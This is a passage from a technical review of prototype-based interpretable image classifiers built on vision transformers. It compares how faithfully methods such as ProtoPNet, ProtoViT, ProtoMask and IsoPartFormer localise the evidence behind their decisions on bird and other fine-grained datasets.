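Narayanan and Bergen first tested the design on artificial images made of handwritten digits, in which the label depended on a digit in one channel on one side of the image. The network with separate channels was 97.8% accurate, compared with 68.5% for a prototype network that combined them. For an image labelled 2, the three prototypes that contributed most all showed a 2 from the correct channel. They print the full training image beside each receptive field for context and state that the rest of that image does not influence the decision.

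## Prototype networks built on vision transformers

PixPNet shortens a convolutional backbone to limit how much of the photograph each cell can depend on. ProtoViT and several other recent prototype networks use a vision transformer instead. The transformer's grid is usually finer than 7×7, but every cell can depend on the whole photograph.

### Patch tokens and self-attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, called a patch token, which also encodes the patch's position. A 224×224-pixel photograph gives 14×14 tokens if the patches are 16 pixels wide, and 16×16 tokens if they are 14 pixels wide. Most models add a class token, which belongs to no patch and comes to represent the whole image. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, often 12, and a prototype network compares its prototypes with the output patch tokens.

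Each block contains a self-attention step, which mixes the tokens. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, write this step out for the class token, and patch tokens go through the same one. Every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network compares its query q with the keys k of all n tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

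a = softmax(q·k_1, …, q·k_n)

It then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the token's old vector. Suppose a token on a branch scores 3 against its own key, 1 against the key of a token on the bird's head and 0 against the key of a token on the sky. The weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so after one block the branch token contains some information about the head.

Softmax attention weights are never exactly zero, so every token can depend on every pixel from the first block on. PixPNet's remedy of cutting the network off early therefore fails for vision transformers, because even a single block gives a mean receptive field of 100% of the image.

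As in convolutional networks, this is only an upper limit. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) finds that patch tokens learn to preserve spatial information, although the last layer seems to spread global information across all of them. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) also finds that tokens still correspond to their positions in the image.

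Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, measured how much an image patch's surroundings affect its vector in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. They processed 900 photographs both whole and cropped along patch boundaries, so that the remaining patches kept the same pixels. They then calculated one minus the cosine similarity of each patch's two vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction. Halfway through the smallest model, the average was 0.23 for background patches far from any object and 0.31 for those next to one. Cropping also changes a patch's position in the grid, which accounts for part of both values.

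### Global information in background tokens

Some tokens on plain background contain a lot of information about the whole image and little about their own patch. Darcet and colleagues discovered this in large models, where such tokens stand out by their norm, or length. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments. They defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms and trained simple classifiers and regressors on single tokens. The results for the largest DINOv2 model were:

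| Task for a single token | Normal token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the patch's position (accuracy) | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 337 | 926 |
| Classify the whole image (accuracy) | 50.0% | 68.3% |

Outlier tokens carry little information about their own patches but a lot about the whole image. Classification from a normal token is also surprisingly accurate for a task with 1,000 classes, so normal tokens may carry global information too. However, a randomly chosen token will often lie on the object, which could also explain the accuracy.

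In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) trace the problem to attention from patch tokens to the class token. In the large DINOv2 model, the affected background tokens gave the class token up to 40% of their attention at layer 15, a few layers before their norms grew sharply. Ma and colleagues then capped this attention in every layer. The average norm of the affected tokens fell from 523 with no cap to 173 with a cap of 0.1, and to 124 when the attention was blocked completely, while the norms of ordinary background tokens barely changed. This is good evidence that attention to the class token helps cause the large norms, though the experiment covered only 100 photographs.

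### How far registers help

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few empty tokens, called registers, where the network can store global information instead of overwriting patch tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model and slightly raise the accuracy of all four model sizes.

Other work from 2026 finds that registers do not reliably improve object localisation from tokens. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token falls inside the object's bounding box. Ma and colleagues tested how well objects can be outlined from the class token's attention, and how well they can be discovered from similarities among patch tokens. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

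| Test | Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best token inside the box | Supervised transformer | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Best token inside the box | OpenCLIP | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Outlining (overlap with the object) | DINOv2 large | 55.2% | 52.0% |
| Outlining (overlap with the object) | DINOv2 giant | 47.4% | 61.4% |
| Discovery on PASCAL VOC 2007 | DINOv2 large | 60.1% | 65.6% |
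| Discovery on PASCAL VOC 2007 | DINOv2 giant | 52.4% | 64.8% |

For comparison, a supervised ResNet's best position falls inside the box in 68.4% of photographs. The discovery test is the most relevant to prototype networks because it compares patch tokens with one another, and registers clearly improve results on it.

Lappe and Giese warn that in large models with registers, the class token draws mostly on the registers, so a clean attention map no longer shows where the model's output came from. This matters less for a prototype network that reads the patch tokens directly, but those tokens can also attend to the registers and so still receive global information.

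In Kumar and Jain's experiment, tokens changed less under cropping in models with registers. To measure the effect of nearby objects, Kumar and Jain compared background tokens at the same image position, because objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph. Tokens next to objects changed no more than distant ones in models without registers, but with registers they changed 8% more in the small model and 20% more in the base model.

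The effect almost disappeared beyond 16 pixels in a 448-pixel photograph, and it weakened towards the network's output. It is too narrow to explain a highlighted region far from the bird. However, the comparison would not detect any information about the object that had spread evenly over the background.

### ProtoPNet with a DINOv2 backbone

In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained several prototype networks on CUB with the same DINOv2 base model. The table gives their results in per cent for five prototypes per class. Distinctiveness is 100% minus the average overlap between boxes around the peaks of a class's prototypes.

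| Network | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3 | 63.8 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8 | 80.4 | 10.3 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 29.3 | 57.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 58.6 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 67.8 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

With a vision transformer backbone, ProtoPNet is about eight points more accurate than the best version with a convolutional backbone, but only 13 of its 1,000 prototypes consistently match the same body part. In the two photographs that Zhu and colleagues show, its strongest matches are mostly scattered over the background rather than on the bird. Two photographs are little evidence on their own, but they fit the low consistency.

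The low distinctiveness means that all five prototypes of a class tend to peak in nearly the same place. The stability score is misleading here because it counts a box as stable if it contains no body part either before or after the noise, which may be why Deformable ProtoPNet scores so well.

High-norm outliers are an unlikely explanation, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in the DINOv2 base model. The backbone alone cannot be the cause either, since TesNet and the network by Huang and colleagues both perform well with it.

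Zhu and colleagues' own method does not adjust prototypes by gradient descent. It computes them as averages of patch tokens, which is why they call the prototypes non-parametric:

1. Take the patch tokens of a class's training photographs from the frozen backbone and discard those on the background.
2. Assign each remaining token to one of the class's prototypes so that the total similarity is as high as possible and every prototype receives about the same number of tokens.
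3. Move each prototype slightly towards the average of its tokens, and repeat with new photographs.
4. Fix the prototypes, add one trainable block to the backbone, and train it to classify the birds while pulling each token towards its assigned prototype.

The equal shares in step 2 prevent one prototype from taking all the tokens. With 1,000 tokens and five prototypes, each would get about 200. Real parts differ in size, so a prototype may have to combine small parts or cover only a portion of a large one.

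Zhu and colleagues also removed components of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints on the assignment | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| Background tokens kept | 28.4% | 64.3% |
| No training of the added block | 63.7% | 78.0% |
| No loss pulling tokens to prototypes | 55.6% | 90.8% |
| Full method | 66.4% | 91.0% |

The frozen backbone already gives a consistency of 63.7%, so its tokens contain usable information about parts. ProtoPNet therefore probably fails because its training only requires one matching token somewhere in the photograph.

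Discarding the background in step 1 keeps it out of the prototypes, but the network still searches every token of a new photograph for the best match. The higher consistency does not establish faithfulness either, as Tomczyk and colleagues showed in their experiment with removed parts.

### Background pixels or stored information about the bird

A highlighted region on the background could have three causes. The software may have drawn it in the wrong place, the network may use the background itself, or a background token may contain information about the bird.

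Upsampling causes some errors. With a 16×16 grid, ProtoPNet's percentile threshold keeps an area equal to about 13 cells, but only one of them determines the similarity score. However, the consistency score uses the map's highest point, which is at or very near the highest-scoring token, so peaks elsewhere in the map cannot explain a consistency of 1.3%.

A researcher could separate the other two causes by editing the photograph in two ways. In the first, they would remove the bird, fill the gap with plausible background and read the prototype's score at the same token. In the second, they would keep the bird, replace the whole background and read the prototype's highest score at any token, because the network may now store the information in a different one.

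| Cause | Bird removed | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the background | Score stays high | Score falls |
| A background token stores information about the bird | Score falls | Score stays high |
| Both | Score falls partly | Score falls partly |

The edits themselves could disturb the network, so the test would need several fillings and a control that replaces an equally large piece of background. Kumar and Jain say that object removal and background replacement experiments are still needed to explain their results. Zhu and colleagues report neither experiment for ProtoPNet.

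Shi and colleagues ran a related test on an ordinary transformer classifier. They ranked the patches by the similarity of their tokens to the class token and masked the highest-ranked ones, which were mostly background, in the input photograph. Accuracy did not fall even with more than half of the patches masked, and it rose by up to 1.2 points. Masking the lowest-ranked patches instead cut accuracy by up to 60 points. The background tokens thus resembled the class token even though the background's pixels contributed little to the classifier's accuracy, which suggests that these tokens had absorbed information about the object.

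The same is probably true of ProtoPNet. Water or branches can give some evidence of a bird's species, but they could hardly be enough to distinguish 200 species with 88% accuracy. If most of ProtoPNet's prototypes do peak on the background, the background tokens must contain a lot of information about the bird.

Limiting attention reduces this spread but lowers accuracy. When Shi and colleagues allowed tokens in a small transformer to attend only within local windows, the share of photographs in which the best token fell inside the object's box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. Using windows in only four layers raised the share to 52.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

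### "The Explainability Illusion"

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) argue in *The Explainability Illusion* that a well-trained transformer need not have locally readable patch tokens. A background token that describes the bird may therefore not be a defect, contrary to what the discussion above assumes.

They tested a common way of reading tokens, which applies the model's classification layer to each patch token as if it were the class token. For a photograph of an elephant, this gives every patch a score for "elephant". They call the result aligned if the elephant's patches score higher on average than the background patches, and inverted if they score lower. The table shows the percentage of photographs with aligned results for some of their models.

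| Model | Aligned photographs |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, a standard classifier | 98.4% |
| DINOv2 base, without → with registers | 94.4% → 97.9% |
| DINOv2 large, without → with registers | 63.5% → 41.1% |
| DINOv2 giant, without → with registers | 75.6% → 96.8% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |
| CLIP-B/16, trained to match images with captions | 2.0% |

Most classifiers were aligned, but DeiT-S/16 was almost completely inverted, even though it is in the same family as DeiT-B/16 and also classifies accurately. Every model trained on images and captions was inverted. Registers helped the giant DINOv2 model but hurt the large one, as Ma and colleagues also found when outlining objects.

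Schaffer and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial images, each with an object patch placed in random noise. The strength of the noise relative to the object affected whether a model was more likely to be aligned or inverted. Even with identical data and settings, a different random starting point could produce an inverted model instead of an aligned one.

Their theoretical argument uses a toy transformer with a single attention block, in which a number α scales the values. For any α that is above 0 or at most −1, some setting of the other weights makes the class token produce exactly the same optimal output. The object's token scores higher on average than the background when α is positive, and lower when α is −1 or less. This difference disappears as α grows very large in either direction. A loss that depends only on the class token's output is therefore the same for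 all these solutions.

This shows that high accuracy does not guarantee readable tokens. The tokens may still contain local information, since an inverted map separates the object from the background, and a different way of reading them might recover what the classification layer misses.

The result also does not transfer directly to prototype networks, because their loss acts on the patch tokens themselves. But ProtoPNet's score does not depend on where the matching vector sits, as in Carmichael and colleagues' swapped grid, so these networks have a similar freedom to move information between positions. A transformer could learn to do this because attention connects all positions.

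### AtomEx and finer grids

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) obtains a finer grid from a transformer without retraining it. The method explains how a trained classifier decides on one class, such as "school bus". It shifts the photograph horizontally and vertically by multiples of 4 pixels to make 16 versions, then runs the transformer on each. Each version gives 14×14 tokens, and interleaving them gives a 56×56 grid with tokens 4 pixels apart instead of 16. Every vector in this grid is an output of the network, whereas upsampling would fill the gaps with averages.

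AtomEx then assigns each token to the most similar of 20 prototypes. Half of the prototypes collect irrelevant regions, and the others form groups such as wheels or window rows. A group adds points if it covers enough of the image. With 5 points needed, one school bus scored 14 and an ambulance scored 2 for its wheels. Across 20 random classes, these scorecards matched the classifier's decisions on 98.4% of test images, counting accepted and rejected images equally. However, most of the rejected images were easy to reject. Among images from the five most similar classes, the scorecards correctly rejected only 62%.

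The finer grid can show small parts and place their borders more precisely. But neighbouring tokens come from patches that share three quarters of their pixels, and each token can still depend on the whole photograph. If a background token encodes information about the bird, the similarity map would still highlight the background, but with a sharper outline.

Tredowicz and colleagues also tried a 112×112 grid, with tokens 2 pixels apart. The share of the highlighted area inside the object's box stayed at 99.4% for beagles and fell from 94.7% to 94.1% for school buses. These were single training runs, but they provide no evidence that higher resolution brings the groups closer to the object.

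Penalising the length of the groups' borders made more difference. On the 56×56 grid, it raised the share inside the box from 81.1% to 94.7% for school buses and reduced the area of all the groups from 45.5% of the image to 18.2%. But 28% of the area in use consisted of specks smaller than a token's patch. The method also failed to follow objects in Swin-B, a transformer whose final cells are 32 pixels wide.

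The groups mark pixels that matter to the classifier. Replacing them with pixels from another image changed the classifier's decision about 70 percentage points more often than replacing an equally shaped region elsewhere. But when deleting a group changed the classifier's decision, the model that AtomEx trained to imitate the classifier followed in only 2–4% of cases. The imitation model can therefore predict the classifier's answers on ordinary photographs without depending on the same evidence.

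## Separating the image into parts before comparison

A network can cut the photograph into parts, encode each part separately, and compare the resulting vectors with prototypes. Each similarity score then depends only on pixels inside one part, because pixels outside it never enter the computation. Masking during training, by comparison, only weakens the influence of outside pixels. Separating the parts works even for vision transformers, in which self-attention otherwise carries information across the whole photograph.

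### Masking before or after the backbone

It matters whether the image is separated into parts before or after the model processes it. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a vector for one part, such as a bird's head, from a vision transformer. Late masking processes the whole photograph and then averages the patch tokens on the head. Early masking lets the head's patches exchange information only with one another, from the first layer on.

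They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes such as bill shape and wing colour from each part's vector. If the vectors are local, the head's vector should predict head attributes much better than the wing's vector. The table shows this advantage for DINOv2 as a difference in mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Photographs | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 0.032 | 0.062 |
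| Faces (CelebA) | 0.018 | 0.265 |

With late masking, the wrong part of a face predicted an attribute almost as well as the right part. On birds, the right part predicted only slightly better than the wrong one even with early masking, probably because the colours of a bird's head and wings are related, so the head gives real evidence about the wings.

Aniraj and colleagues then built a two-stage network. The first stage processes the whole image to find the parts, and the second encodes each part separately. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) had already used two stages to keep a transformer from using anything outside the selected regions.

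The separation has to be complete. On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues measured how often the part with the strongest evidence for a finding overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. The rate was 0.58 for a network with only the first stage. It fell to 0.28 when the second stage used soft masks, which let other regions contribute weakly. With binary masks it was 0.56, or 0.76 when training also used the second stage's errors to adjust the masks. An isolated part contains no information from its surroundings, so its mask has to expand until it covers the relevant area. The second stage roughly doubles the computation.

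### ProtoMask

The network in *ProtoMask* applies early masking to ProtoPNet with a convolutional backbone:

1. A general-purpose segmentation model, SAM2 or SLIT, divides the photograph into masks.
2. The software crops the photograph to the bounding box of each of the largest masks and enlarges the crops. Each crop is called a view. With SAM2, a bird photograph has 11 views.
3. A ResNet50 processes each view separately and turns it into a single vector.
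4. The network compares each prototype with all the vectors and keeps the highest similarity, log(1 + 1/d²), which is ProtoPNet's formula with ε set to 0.
5. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the class scores, as in ProtoPNet.

Projection ties each prototype to one view of a training photograph. There is no grid of cells, so the software has no similarity map to enlarge and can show the matching view itself. But a view is a rectangle, so it may include background or neighbouring parts outside the mask.

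*ProtoMask* still uses PRP, which traces a score back to pixels, to show where the evidence lies within a view. Any errors in the PRP map are confined to that view, as they would be with a small receptive field. In one example, the view is a bird's head.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. ProtoMask received full photographs. For the other networks, the left value is for full photographs and the right value is for photographs cropped to the annotated bounding box.

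| Network | CUB | Stanford Dogs | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| ProtoMask with SLIT | 60.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| PIP-Net | 71.8 / 74.4 | 73.7 / 78.0 | 82.2 / 86.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 63.5 / 68.6 | 72.1 / 75.2 | 73.4 / 81.9 |
| ProtoPool | 67.2 / 67.7 | 72.1 / 76.8 | 77.1 / 81.3 |

On full photographs, ProtoMask with SAM2 was the most accurate network for birds and dogs and came second for cars. Some of this advantage probably comes from enlarging the object, since cropping also helped the other networks. All the networks used the same backbone and a shared training procedure that did not suit them equally well, so their accuracies are lower than in the original papers.

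ProtoMask's regions also lie on the bird more often. On full photographs, the share of the region on the bird was 70%, compared with 44% for ProtoPNet, 45% for ProtoPool and 23% for PIP-Net. *ProtoMask* reports these values as "Background Overlap", the share of the region off the bird. Its "Object Overlap" is the share of the bird that the region covers, which was 43% for ProtoMask and at most 22% for the others. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, which defines both measures, counts a low share of the bird covered as better, because a part should cover only a little of the object.

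### When the masks are poor

A region that covers 43% of a bird is too large to count as a part. ProtoMask's prototypes also tend to match the same region. On average, the rectangles around two of its five best-matching prototypes in a photograph overlapped in 78% of their combined area, compared with 47% for ProtoPNet on full photographs and 16% for PIP-Net.

*ProtoMask* attributes the problem to the segmentation models, which divide similar photographs differently. If the head has its own mask in one photograph but shares a mask with the breast in the next, a head prototype has no matching mask in the second. Even with settings chosen to make the masks as consistent as possible, masks with the same meaning recurred within a class only 9.0% of the time for SAM2 and 7.5% for SLIT. A mask of the whole bird probably recurs most reliably, which would explain why so many prototypes converge on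 large, overlapping regions.

SLIT produces finer masks than SAM2, but accuracy on birds was 13 points lower with SLIT. Small masks also lead to blurred views, because the tiny crops have to be enlarged.

ProtoMask scored only 6.1% on an adapted consistency measure, which averages how often a region contains each body part, while ProtoPNet scored 63.9% on full photographs. Inconsistent masks may partly explain ProtoMask's low score, but it is still surprising because regions this large should contain several body parts in most photographs.

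### Isolated part graphs

IsoPartFormer, the network that Tomczyk and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by learning one set of parts for the whole dataset. The same numbered part is meant to cover the same region of every bird. It finds the parts without annotations:

1. Group the patch features of a frozen DINOv2 model into clusters, and keep those that the class token attends to in most of 300 training photographs. These form the foreground.
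2. Crop the photograph to the foreground.
3. Assign each foreground patch to the nearest of six learned centres. Patches assigned to the same centre form a part.

The centres are trained on small classification tasks that compare the parts of different photographs, with extra loss terms that favour compact parts of reasonable size. Each part also has finer sub-parts, 16 in all, which compete only with one another. These sub-parts matched the anatomy that CUB's annotators marked much more closely than 16 parts learned directly.

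Each part then passes through the transformer separately, with its own class and register tokens and without the patch tokens from the rest of the image. If the head covers 40 patches, attention uses only those 40 patch tokens and the head's class and register tokens. The software also shifts the position codes to centre each part on the grid.

Some evidence comes from combinations of parts, such as a black head with a yellow belly. IsoPartFormer therefore also encodes each of the 15 possible pairs of parts by passing the tokens of both parts together through the last four of the transformer's 40 blocks. The parts are the nodes of a graph, and the pairs are its edges. Each species has one prototype for every part and one for every pair.

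### The class score as an exact sum

For a species c, the contributions of part k and of the pair u, v are

z_k = s · w_k · (cos(f_k, P_k) − 1)

z_uv = (s′ / E) · (cos(f_uv, Q_uv) − 1)

Here f is the vector of the part or pair, P and Q are the species' prototypes, w_k is the part's share of the foreground, E is the number of pairs, and s and s′ are learned scales. A perfect match contributes 0, and a worse match contributes a negative number. The class score is the sum of all contributions.

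Suppose a bird has only a head (30% of its area) and a body (70%), with s = 20 and s′ = 10. This table uses invented numbers to show the cosine similarities and contributions for two species.

| Term | Species A | Species B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 → −0.6 | 0.50 → −3.0 | 2.4 |
| Body | 0.80 → −2.8 | 0.80 → −2.8 | 0 |
| Pair | 0.85 → −1.5 | 0.70 → −3.0 | 1.5 |
| Class score | −4.9 | −8.8 | 3.9 |

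Species A scores 3.9 higher, with the head contributing 2.4 and the pair 1.5. The body looks equally like both species, so it does not help separate them. IsoPartFormer's explanations work the same way, except that they compare the predicted species with the average of the next three.

Any linear last layer gives an exact sum, but isolation also makes each term depend only on the pixels it is credited to. The explanation can therefore be used to predict what happens when a part is removed. Removal deletes the terms that contain the part and changes E, but leaves the similarities of the remaining parts and pairs unchanged. On 500 test photographs, the effect calculated from the displayed terms differed from the measured effect by an average of 0.002, compared with an average effect of 2.7.

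The pair terms seem to record which parts occur together. When Tomczyk and colleagues stopped the two parts of a pair from attending to each other, accuracy on CUB stayed at 91.8%. A version that uses less computation could therefore build the pairs from the separate parts.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of IsoPartFormer, the same network without isolation, and an ordinary classifier built on the same large DINOv2 backbone.

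| Dataset | IsoPartFormer | Without isolation | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Aircraft | 91.5 | 94.6 | 93.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.3 | 95.0 | 95.1 |

Isolating the parts lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.1 points here, and by 1.5 to 3.2 points with a smaller DINOv2 backbone. IsoPartFormer needs 3.5 times as much computation as the ordinary classifier. Finding the foreground and the parts accounts for almost three quarters of that computation.

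### ProtoViT restricted to its own regions

Tomczyk and colleagues also used isolation to test existing networks. If the regions in an explanation contain the evidence for a decision, a network should still classify well when given only those regions.

ProtoViT did worst. Each of its prototypes consists of up to four vectors, which it matches with neighbouring patch tokens. It draws squares around the matching patches, without upsampling. The tokens have already passed through self-attention, so they can carry information from outside the squares. ProtoViT also subtracts the class token from each one, which adds information about the whole photograph to every comparison. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, which introduced ProtoViT, nevertheless presents the squares as exact pictures of the tokens used.

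For each test photograph, Tomczyk and colleagues took the regions that matched the predicted species' prototypes, about nine per photograph, which together covered 16% of the image on average. They encoded each region alone and then applied ProtoViT's usual decision rule. They repeated the test with IsoPartFormer's six larger parts in place of ProtoViT's own regions. The table shows accuracy on CUB in per cent, where guessing would give 0.5%.

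| What the network sees | Trained on full photographs | Released model, trained on cropped birds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Own regions | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Own regions, after retraining | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Larger parts | 8.1 | 35.0 |
| Larger parts, after retraining | 44.8 | 68.6 |

In the spatial misalignment benchmark, by contrast, ProtoViT lost only 2.6 points of accuracy. The two results are compatible because the benchmark makes limited changes to outside pixels, whereas isolation removes them. A network can tolerate such changes and still depend heavily on those pixels.

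### Unfamiliar inputs and small regions

A network trained on whole photographs may fail on fragments because its training included none. In the two networks where Tomczyk and colleagues tried both methods of isolating regions, deleting the other tokens gave the same accuracy as blocking attention to them, so the choice of method does not explain the failure in those networks.

Retraining answers more of the objection because it lets the network get used to fragments. It raised the released ProtoViT from 0.6% to 19.9%, so unfamiliarity explains some of the collapse but far from all. The retraining covered only the last four blocks and the layers after them. Retraining everything might have helped more, although it did not in the part-based transformer by Zhu and colleagues. That network reached 80.3% with the last four blocks retrained and 76.8% with all twelve, because it then began to memorise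 the training photographs.

The size of the regions matters more for ProtoViT. The version trained on full photographs reached only 22.3% accuracy without retraining, even when all its regions were encoded together so that they could exchange information. Most of the bird was missing from the input. For the released model, switching to larger parts raised accuracy after retraining from 19.9% to 68.6%, closing almost three quarters of the gap to 86.6%.

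The remaining 18 points suggest that ProtoViT also relies on exchange between parts, but they do not measure how much. IsoPartFormer reached over 90% with parts of this kind, so the parts contain enough information to identify most birds. However, IsoPartFormer uses a stronger backbone than ProtoViT, which may account for some of the difference.

A ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone gives clearer evidence about the exchange of information between regions, because its regions cover the entire photograph and separating them hides none of it. Separation still cut the model's accuracy from 83.5% to 42.6%, and retraining raised it only to 54.3%.

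The released ProtoViT therefore cannot make its decisions from the squares it displays. The loss also reflects how unusual the isolated inputs are, so Tomczyk and colleagues warn against concluding from it that 99% of the model's evidence comes from elsewhere.

They also gave the network by Zhu and colleagues a larger backbone, and it classified 9.3% of photographs correctly from the foreground alone and 90.0% from the background alone. A background encoded alone has no access to the bird, so the 90.0% suggests that much of the bird was counted as background, rather than supporting their conclusion that the network keeps its evidence in background tokens.

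### The division into parts is not isolated

Once the parts are fixed, pixels outside a part cannot change its vector. They can still affect which parts are chosen, because that step uses the whole photograph.

The outlines of the parts could carry information about the species. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by filling every part with a uniform colour while keeping its shape. The part terms then identified 0.7% of the birds, barely more than chance, so the outlines alone are almost useless to the classifier.

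The background can still affect the outcome by changing where the software finds the parts. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the background of each photograph with that of another. When they kept the original parts, IsoPartFormer's part evidence did not change. When the software found the parts again in the edited photograph, the prediction changed in 21.5% of cases, slightly more often than in the same network without isolation (18.5%). A plain background changed the prediction in only 1.5% of cases. Checking whether the background influenced a decision therefore requires testing the whole system, including the search for parts.

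### Which pixels mattered, and whether the match makes sense

Isolating a part shows which pixels could affect its score, but not which of them the network used. The score for a part labelled as the breast may depend on its colour, its streaks or the strip of background along its edge. That strip can be substantial, since about 19% of the pixels in IsoPartFormer's foreground lie outside the bird.

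Smaller parts would narrow the possibilities, at a modest cost in accuracy. IsoPartFormer reached 92.5% on CUB with three parts and 90.9% with twelve.

A faithful region can also be a poor explanation for a person. IsoPartFormer does not project its prototypes, which are learned vectors, so the software illustrates each one with similar parts from training photographs. Across all prototypes, 99.2% of the five closest training parts belong to the right species. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* objects to illustrating unprojected prototypes this way, because even the closest example may be far from the prototype.

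Tomczyk and colleagues tested their explanations in a pilot study with 33 people. In one task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species. They succeeded in 43.4% of trials with IsoPartFormer, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 40.4% with Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps for ordinary classifiers. With 99 trials per method, these differences are too small to be meaningful. In the other task, participants judged from a single explanation whether the network's prediction was right. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on this task, and participants reached 53.4% with IsoPartFormer and 64.6% with Grad-CAM.
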